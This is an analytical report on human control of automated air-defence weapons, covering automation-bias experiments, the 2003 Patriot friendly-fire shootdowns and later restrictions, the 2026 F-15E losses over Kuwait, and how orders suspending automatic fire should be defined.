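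The curve is real but shallow, and it measures reliance more than error, since a switch to the right answer counts the same as a switch to the wrong one. These participants also got only about 53% of the practice aircraft right. The experiment is still a warning for anyone designing a veto window, because people switched more in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft or gave less time.

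In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people two, five or ten seconds to compare a pair of faces, then showed them an automated system's answer. Participants relied more on the system when they had less time. A short window therefore does harm in two ways, because the operator checks fewer targets and defers more to the system on those they do check.

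*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how a robot's advice affects people's decisions to fire a missile. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol. They said which symbol it had carried, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire. The robot said that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

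| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people did worse after a disagreement with the robot than they would have by flipping a coin. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect. When a version of it displayed its opinion in a text box, people still changed their minds about two thirds of the time.

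These participants gave way much more often than those in the aircraft experiments, partly because Holbrook and colleagues calculated the rate only from trials in which the robot disagreed. Another reason is that the symbol had disappeared, so participants could not check it again. They rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and those who held firm had been more confident than those who gave in. They also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. An air defence operator can often recheck the track data, but may learn the truth only after the missile has hit.

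Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military targeting. It is best read as a test of what people do when their memory is fading, they cannot check it, and they receive confident advice.

Warning people that an automated aid can err somewhat reduces the mistakes they make after using it. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples by their proportion of dark and light cells, with an aid that was wrong about one type of sample. In the first phase, people without the aid misjudged 4% of those samples, while people with it misjudged about a third. In the second phase, the error rate was 24% among people who had used the aid without a warning, 15% among those who had been warned that it could err, and 6% among those who had never had it. A line in a training manual might reduce weapon operators' errors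 similarly, but it would not bring them down to the rate of people who had never used an aid.

### Approval compared with veto

All these experiments tested approval, because people received advice and then made a decision. They cannot show how often a person fails to step in when a machine is about to act by itself. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, which matter most for a veto.

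Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent (approval) and management by exception (veto), along with manual control. Participants supervised up to four simulated drones searching for targets, with decision aids of differing reliability. Management by consent produced the best performance, situation awareness and trust. When the aids were less reliable, people trusted them less as the number of drones grew, but trust fell less when the person took an active part in planning and decisions.

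A 2004 follow-up by the same group is harder to use as evidence because later accounts of it disagree. Cummings and Mitchell write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the follow-up found no difference between the arrangements. The 2007 review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cites both the follow-up and the earlier study as showing that consent is better.

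Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment, which is closer to a weapon crew's job. Twelve people, including students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action, with up to 30 seconds' notice. Occasionally, a text message cancelled a target. To prevent a wrong shot, the operator had to remember the message and connect it with a coloured box that appeared later elsewhere on the display.

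The operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. Those with a veto made more of these mistakes than those at the two middle levels, which Cummings and Mitchell see as a possible case of automation bias. The evidence for that is weak, because operators who fired every weapon manually also made more mistakes than the middle groups, and the differences between levels were not statistically significant. With three people in a group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

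The operators with a veto had fewer tasks and more time to watch, and they scored highest on questions about what was happening. They still allowed weapons to be fired at cancelled targets. Knowing the general situation evidently did not ensure that they checked each shot against the latest orders.

Approval didn't do well here either. At the level most like consent, the software pointed out coming bottlenecks and recommended schedule changes. This group scored worst of all in the busy sessions because its members kept asking for delays and overloaded themselves with work. The result is better evidence about one scheduling tool than about approving shots. But Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reasonably draw a general lesson from results like these, that consent keeps the number of tasks high and can overwhelm the operator.

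Consent has a modest advantage in small simulations when the workload is manageable, but nobody has shown that this advantage holds under a heavy workload. The case for requiring approval in weapons rests more on the harm a missed check could cause than on any proof that people check better when they approve. For this reason, Cummings and Mitchell advise against management by exception where releasing a weapon by mistake would have serious consequences, but suggest it for safer work such as reconnaissance.

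### How far the results apply to trained crews

Most of the participants were civilians or students at a screen, and none of the experiments tested a qualified missile crew at its own console. Doctors are a better comparison in one respect, because they are experts doing their own job. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

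Expertise helped a lot, but the experts still lost more than a third of their accuracy points. The cadets also still made errors, at roughly half the civilian rate. Missile crews would probably make them too.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied how 62 US military cadets responded to advice after working for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command exercise. The cadets faced a choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary readiness to listen to a teammate, which armies generally encourage. The dilemma had no right answer,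 so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake.

Conditions in the field differ from the laboratory in ways that both help and hinder judgment. Crews train for months, know their equipment, and can question each other. They also work tired and frightened, and they see far fewer machine errors. Holbrook's robot disagreed at random in half of all trials, and the radiologists' AI was wrong in three of every ten later cases. An operator whose system has been right for a year has much less reason to doubt it than these participants had. The percentages from these studies are therefore not a reliable guide to how a Patriot crew would perform, but such a crew probably also tends to defer when unsure and short of time.

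Equipment and training can affect how well people approve and veto. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that operators can trust a system too little as well as too much, and that those using systems that keep learning will need repeated training as the system's behaviour changes. Displays that explain the software's reasoning may help, though Puscas notes that they also add complexity, which is a problem for an operator with only 15 seconds. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, calls for tests of override and abort controls in 2029 to 2030, with real operators on representative missions, using the communication links they would actually have.

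### Approved shots that went wrong

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the launch about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off; the ship's Aegis system did not fire automatically. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and his crew had told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards it. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and answering in the transponder mode that airliners use.

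Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This slightly overstates what Aegis did. It supplied the aircraft's height, course and transponder replies, and people had to identify the aircraft from these. But the correct information was on the ship, and the approval step did not get it to the man who gave approval. More suspicion of the machine, the usual remedy for automation bias, would not have helped the passengers.

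In Gaza, the dispute is about whether human approval was a meaningful check. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate one officer could get through 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift, compared with 96 at five minutes each.

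The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, also think the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without records of the reviews.

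If Kahn and colleagues are right, giving the reviewers more time might not have saved many lives. Suppose a commander accepts a list on which nine names in ten are correct, and tells reviewers to confirm only that each name meets that standard. The reviewers could spend an hour on each name, follow their instructions perfectly, and still approve ten wrong people in every hundred.

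## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the two restrictions that followed

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart during the invasion of Iraq. The crew almost certainly approved the first shot. The system fired the second by itself, even though commanders had already restricted automatic fire. After the second loss, they restricted it much more severely.

### The Tornado

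At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

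The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains how the software made this mistake. Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile, and its criteria covered so many of the types available worldwide that they also fit an aircraft starting its descent to land. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

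The board also concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. It rejected the idea that the navigator had switched the transponder off. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler, unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, but its Mode 4 equipment was working, and the board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, therefore overstates the effect of the missing codes when it says that the battery could not have seen even a working transponder.

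The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to Scharre, a 22-year-old second lieutenant had to make the decision, using older equipment than she had trained on. She asked the other Patriot units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars might not have been positioned to detect it.

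She had about a minute to decide. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to fire early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

### Whether the crew approved the shot

The accounts of the launch agree that people fired the missile. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched it under the rules for self-defence. US Central Command, which ran the war, also found that the crew fired in self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the crew as acting on the computer's recommendation.

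The crew very probably approved the shot at the Tornado. The British board had statements from American witnesses, and its account is specific. Other sources give a different impression. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to switch Patriot to automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". But both were describing how the Army ran Patriot in general, and neither says that the system fired at the Tornado without approval.

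The word "autonomous" has added to the confusion. The British board listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, and Flight International (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode". Both meant that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters and other units. A reader who knows the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon could easily take the word to mean that the battery had fired by itself.

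If the crew approved the shot, a ban on automatic fire would not have saved the Tornado. In that case, approval failed because the crew had the wrong label for the aircraft, no transponder reply and almost no outside information. Automation bias may have contributed, but a sceptical crew with the same evidence might also have fired.

### The F-16 and the standby order

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, in preparation for firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot fired first, and his anti-radiation missile knocked out the radar without hurting the crew.

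The Air Force insisted that the pilot did not know the radar was American. An article on the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quotes another F-16 pilot as saying, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Patriot radars had locked on to allied aircraft often enough that some pilots had dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and radioed for help to break the lock.

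Commanders then ordered Patriot batteries to put their launchers on standby. Hawley says the order came after the Tornado shootdown, while Scharre places it after both incidents. On standby, a battery could still detect, track and classify objects, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which some accounts call "operate". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before the system engaged anything.

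Scharre reports that the Army also told crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, because it now knew that Patriot could misidentify an aircraft as one. Crews still used automatic mode against ballistic missiles. They therefore had to ready a launcher and approve the shot before Patriot fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, but only had to ready a launcher before it fired at a supposed ballistic missile.

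The order to use semi-automatic mode would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, since the Patriot crew had already approved that shot. The standby order was better suited to the problem because it added a delay, which the British board found would probably have corrected the label. But it did not address the broad classification criteria or the missing IFF codes.

Leaving Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles made sense only if the system would not report missiles that weren't there. Riggs, a Dallas television journalist, spent weeks before the invasion with the 5-52, a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes false ballistic missile tracks appearing repeatedly on the battalion's screens, and an officer writing daily reports about them. Once, an employee of the manufacturer threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers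 not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had just come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. This account is hard to reconcile with Scharre's description of later false tracks as "novel and unexpected".

A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion. An internal Army report quoted by Riggs found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. So there was evidence against trusting ballistic missile tracks before the standby order, and some of it came from the battalion that later shot down the second aircraft.

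### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. An American early warning aircraft was tracking both as friendly, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown aircraft, and it did not match its tracks to those already marked friendly.

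Then a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery itself. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The operators were also expecting an attack, because intelligence briefings had predicted missiles with chemical warheads in that area.

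The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Two interceptors flew towards the target's predicted position. The F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw them, reported them over the radio and tried to evade them. Both hit his aircraft and killed him.

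The sources disagree about what the operators saw on their screens. In Hawley's 2017 account, they saw a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys a target by colliding with it. They searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet instead. Scharre adds that White's transponder was working and that Patriot showed his jet separately, as an aircraft. CNA and Central Command say instead that Patriot misclassified the jet itself, as Hawley did in an earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007).

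This may never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working. It matters for prevention because a transponder reply protects an aircraft only if the system connects the reply with the track it is about to fire at. If the target was a false track, White's transponder could have worked perfectly without preventing the shootdown.

Interference would also make the agreement between the batteries weaker evidence of a real missile. Scharre suggests that Patriot radars interfered with one another because the Army had spread the units in a line along the road to Baghdad, closer to each other's beams than in their usual pattern. If the same interference can affect several radars, two batteries' reports of the same missile are not independent.

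### Why standby did not prevent the second shootdown

Patriot fired automatically at a ballistic missile when three conditions were met: it had classified a track as a threat, it was set to automatic mode, and a launcher was ready. The standby order removed only the third condition. When the track appeared on 2 April, only the launchers' status was preventing the system from firing, so the order to prepare them was enough to make it fire.

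Once a launcher was ready, the system would therefore fire if the operators did nothing, whereas before it would not have. Switching to automatic mode makes the same change. The tactical director evidently expected to ready the launchers first and decide about the target afterwards. But with the batteries in automatic mode, any second check of the target had to come before the order to ready the launchers, and the system's settings did not require one.

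The director also gave the order from the battalion command centre, while the automatic setting was in force at the batteries. Hawley says that the director either did not know about the setting or forgot, in the heat of the moment, what it would do. If the batteries had first switched to semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers, as the director intended, and a person would still have had to approve the shot.

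The Washington Post's report of Central Command's summary gives a simpler version, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, the standby order did give people a second look, and they made the wrong decision. The fuller version is more convincing. CNA also describes an order to switch to operate mode, followed a few seconds later by an automatic engagement. Riggs had reported much the same from Army sources ten months before Central Command released its summary. (Scharre's agreement counts for less, because he wrote the preface to Hawley's account.)

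On that version, White died in an automated engagement, since nobody approved the shot. People still had a brief chance to abort the interceptors in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort them and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

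CNA makes a stronger criticism, that the operator did not examine the track data before giving the order. The display had a function that could have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, the interceptors were in the air before anyone could check.

Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had more time. Its screen had shown the second F/A-18 as an unknown aircraft, then suddenly showed it as a ballistic missile too. Riggs reports that the battery received orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not shoot. Commanders had wanted the standby order to allow this kind of second look, which probably saved another pilot.

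### The withdrawal of authority to fire

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Hawley reports that a battery could then fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically authorised it.

Trench Art relays a different account of the second restriction, by Lambeth, in which commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF code, which was more reliable. The two accounts are compatible, since Hawley describes who could permit a shot and Lambeth describes how crews could set up the weapon. A battery without authority to fire could still have fired by itself if its crew had left it in automatic mode with a launcher ready, so the Air Force's order would work only if someone changed the mode or kept the launchers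 on standby. The evidence for the ban on automatic mode is second-hand, but the ban fits the order that Hawley describes.

Lambeth's account is also consistent with Hawley's statement that Patriot stayed in automatic mode under the first restriction, because the ban Lambeth describes came later. The table combines the accounts.

| | After the Tornado | After the F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | On standby until someone ordered them ready | Not described |
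| Supposed anti-radiation missile | Crew had to approve the shot | Air Force had to authorise the shot |
| Supposed ballistic missile | System fired automatically once a launcher was ready | Air Force had to authorise the shot; automatic mode barred, according to Lambeth |

It is not clear how quickly the second restriction reached every battery. Riggs reports that on the day after White's death, the battery involved saw 15 ballistic missile tracks at once while out of contact with the command centre. His sources said it still had authority to shoot in that situation. Its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

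After the second restriction, Patriot caused no more friendly-fire losses in that campaign. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, and says that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. By good luck, no more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot did not fire again during the campaign. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether the Air Force could have authorised a shot in time.

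According to Scharre, the battery that had shot down the Tornado hit an Iraqi ballistic missile the next night and two more before the end of the war. At least some of these launches probably took place under the first restriction, the standby order, which suggests that crews could ready their launchers in time to stop real missiles.

### The numbers and the inquiries

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2007 study gives the resulting friendly-fire rate as 18%. Scharre gives 25% (three incidents out of 12) because he also counts the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar. Scharre's figure is a fair count of all friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, but Hawley's is a better measure of Patriot's own mistakes.

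Patriot did well against missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* states that the system destroyed all nine missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. This is consistent with the figure of 18%, because Patriot had only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, so even a very rare error could account for a large share of the launches. If each of the 60 or so Patriot units could have seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and one fatal mistake in a million would have produced two or three shootdowns. The real number of chances was lower, since no unit covered the whole sky, but the Defense Science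 Board also put it in the millions.

The inquiries agreed on much of what went wrong but gave the causes different weight. Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to the failure of its transponder. The British board listed that failure among several contributory factors, along with Patriot's classification criteria, the crew's training and isolation, and route planning for aircraft. It noted that the Tornado's return route took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the board's work recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off. Such a check might have revealed the Tornado's fault before the aircraft came near a Patriot battery on its return.

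The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls in the air defence system as a whole. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot and the other air defence systems did not share and match their tracks well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating methods suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The board recommended more operator control over the system's major actions, with changes to the software, displays and training.

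Hawley's study for the Army began when the general in charge of the Patriot school asked how to keep operators alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. Hawley put much of the blame for the shootdowns on decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the Army had not covered it in operator training. Training emphasised drills over judgement, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

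Hawley was not surprised by the shootdowns. He had warned the Army about using Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley and the Defense Science Board both wanted people to have more control over firing decisions, but by 2017 Hawley was much less confident that people could exercise it. He wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that he was no longer sure what adequate training would be. He thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

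Hawley still did not want to abolish automatic fire. He advised treating the system as fallible, letting crews learn from experience when to trust it, and training them on difficult cases instead of routine drills. The Army did add some training on incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley reported that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes when operational tests of later software departed from the script.

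## What counts as an error and what counts as a suspension

In 2003 commanders restricted Patriot within days of each shootdown, long before the inquiries had explained what went wrong. Most commanders who suspend automatic fire after an error will likewise be acting on a guess about the cause.

An error here is a shot at a target that the force would not have fired at if it had known what the target was. A near miss also counts, such as a launch that someone stops at the last moment. An interceptor that misses a real missile is a failure but not an error here, because nobody would respond to it by making the weapon slower to fire.

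### Five kinds of error

In a mechanical malfunction, a part breaks or jams and the weapon does something that neither its software nor its crew ordered. In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at the South African army's Lohatlha training area swung round during an exercise and fired into nearby soldiers, killing nine and wounding 14. Early press reports suggested the gun's computer was at fault, but the defence ministry later blamed a broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. If that is right, requiring a person to approve each target would not have helped, because the gun was not aiming at a target.

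An automated weapon can misclassify a target without malfunctioning. In 2003, Patriot applied its criteria for anti-radiation missiles as its designers intended, and a Tornado jet descending to land met them. A technician who tested the classification software the next morning would have found it working normally. Any other battery with the same software and settings would probably have classified the flight the same way.

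Operator error means that a person misread, mis-set or misused working equipment. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran at first blamed a technical fault in the aircraft, then admitted the shootdown three days later. According to Iran's 2021 accident report, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it properly, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but appeared to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission. A Canadian government team that studied the case objected that Iran had not produced evidence for much of this account.

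A weapon and its crew may both perform well and still hit the wrong thing if the data is bad. An American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people. US officials said planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby, and none of the databases they checked showed the embassy at its current address. China did not accept the explanation. Lost communications have a similar effect, since the correct information exists but does not reach the person or software that needs it.

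The last kind of error comes from enemy deception. In 2022 Ukraine set out wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. An enemy who learns what a weapon's software identifies as a threat could also try to make the weapon fire at friendly aircraft, which would be worse than wasting missiles.

Many cases have more than one kind of cause. Flight 752 involved both a misaligned launcher and a lost message, and the Tornado shootdown also had several kinds of causes. An investigator can list all the causes and weigh them later, but a commander has to decide which will still be present when the next aircraft flies past.

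### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to mistaken fire from Kuwaiti "air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

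"Air defenses" can mean missile batteries or fighters. Newdick (2026) reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* that the shootdown was at first rumoured to be the work of a ground-based system such as Patriot. At that point nobody outside the investigation could rule out any of the five kinds of error: Patriot's software might have mislabelled the jets, a crew might have misread a display, a launcher might have malfunctioned, transponder replies might have been lost, or Iran might have tricked the defenders.

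The theory that a Patriot was responsible weakened within a day. By 3 March, people familiar with the case had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading explanation, and The Wall Street Journal had reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was to blame. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) still said the general consensus was that a Patriot was responsible, and it drew lessons about AI from the incident.

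A video that appeared soon afterwards strongly suggests that a fighter was responsible. Nobody has confirmed that it is authentic, but it shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, and Newdick thought the damage fitted a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that, in such a shot, the radar locks on to a target almost at once and points the missile at it, and a cue to shoot appears when the target is within range. The pilot then fires by pressing the trigger. The cue does not identify the aircraft, so the pilot still has to know whose it is.

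Nobody has explained how a pilot could make that mistake three times at close range. The former pilot thought that an accidental launch might account for one loss but not for three. He also wondered whether a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot had then "seen what he wanted to see". He found even that barely plausible. Another fighter pilot raised the possibility of a deliberate attack, which would not be an error. Visual checks do not always prevent mistakes, however. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s checked their targets visually and still shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

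Iran has offered its own explanation. In June, state television interviewed three pilots who said they had raided a US base in Kuwait in two old F-5 fighters, flying below 50 feet in radio silence, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting at the Americans. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reported the claim and described the account of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 as also uncorroborated. The pilots have an obvious reason to want the credit. Such a raid could explain why Kuwaiti forces were nervous, but not why they failed to recognise an F-15E from a short distance.

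Kuwait accepted responsibility and both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026). Naylor (2026), in *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior*, states as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three losses as friendly fire and gives no cause. It is also not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their transponders on.

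A person in a cockpit most likely pressed a trigger three times, so these were probably not automated engagements. Software may have played a part earlier, for example in what a ground controller saw on screen, but no public evidence shows that it did. Nine months later, the incident still does not fit clearly under any one kind of error.

If a Kuwaiti commander had suspended automatic fire by the country's Patriots on the morning of 2 March, the order would probably have restricted a weapon that had nothing to do with the losses, while Iran was firing ballistic missiles. It would still have been reasonable for an hour or two, given the rumours and Patriot's history. Batteries record their launches, so a commander can find out fairly quickly whether one fired at about the right time and in about the right direction, but finding out why it fired takes much longer.

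The same gap appeared when the US Air Force lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Within two days, Central Command concluded that another American aircraft had shot it down. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the shooter was probably also an F-16 and that both were defending ships and US forces against Iranian missiles and drones. Investigators have yet to explain the mistake. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term could describe an error caused by a broken part, a wrong label or a confused pilot.

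### Suspension and the orders that resemble it

A suspension is a temporary order that stops a class of automated engagements until stated conditions are met. People easily confuse it with several other orders that make a weapon fire less.

| Order | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Aborting a shot | One missile already in flight | The system can fire again at once, even at the same track |
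| Hold fire | Firing at a target now, in an emergency | Normal firing resumes when someone lifts the order |
| Standby | Any launch until someone readies a launcher | Automatic fire, once a launcher is ready |
| Return to human approval | Automated engagements by that weapon | Any shot that a person approves |
| Withdrawal of delegated authority | Firing on the unit's own decision | Shots that a higher command authorises |
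| Suspension | A class of automated engagements | Whatever the fallback mode allows |
| Withdrawal from service | All use of the weapon | Nothing, until the weapon returns |
| Permanent ban | All use covered by the ban | Nothing, and no return is planned |

In American air defence doctrine, "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to keep missiles already in flight from reaching the target. A crew that mistakes it for the similar-sounding control status "weapons hold" could let a missile continue towards a friendly aircraft.

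Switching a weapon back to human approval is a change of mode. A crew may do this because the night is quiet or interceptors are scarce, and may reverse it a minute later. The change becomes part of a suspension when an order forbids the crew to return to automatic fire until something specific has happened. While automatic fire is suspended, the weapon operates under human approval, which is its fallback mode.

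A suspension should take the weapon out of automatic mode. Neither a standby order nor a withdrawal of authority does this by itself, which is how a Patriot battery could still fire at the F/A-18 in 2003 despite the standby order.

### What an order has to specify

Five details define a suspension: what it covers, what mode the weapon falls back to, what triggers it, who has authority over it, and what ends it. After the losses in Kuwait, the country's military said that "joint technical measures were taken", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The statement included none of these details, so the measures could have been anything from new transponder codes to a complete halt.

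The scope of a suspension order is the set of weapons, targets, places and times it covers. The kind of error, as far as it is known, should determine the scope. A broken pin may justify stopping one gun, or all guns with the same part. A misclassification calls for stopping every battery that runs the same software, and bad data calls for stopping every system that uses the same source, regardless of manufacturer. If an operator made the mistake, suspending automatic fire may do harm, because it gives more decisions to the same operators.

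Describing targets by the software's own labels is risky because the suspension order then depends on the classifier that made the mistake. Suppose the software mistakes an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and a commander responds by barring automatic fire at "anti-radiation missiles". If the software next labels an aircraft a ballistic missile, the order does not cover that aircraft and the weapon may fire. A commander can reduce this problem by defining the scope with measurements instead, such as every track below a certain height inside an air corridor. That works for a real aircraft with the wrong label but can fail for a false track, because its recorded height may also be false.

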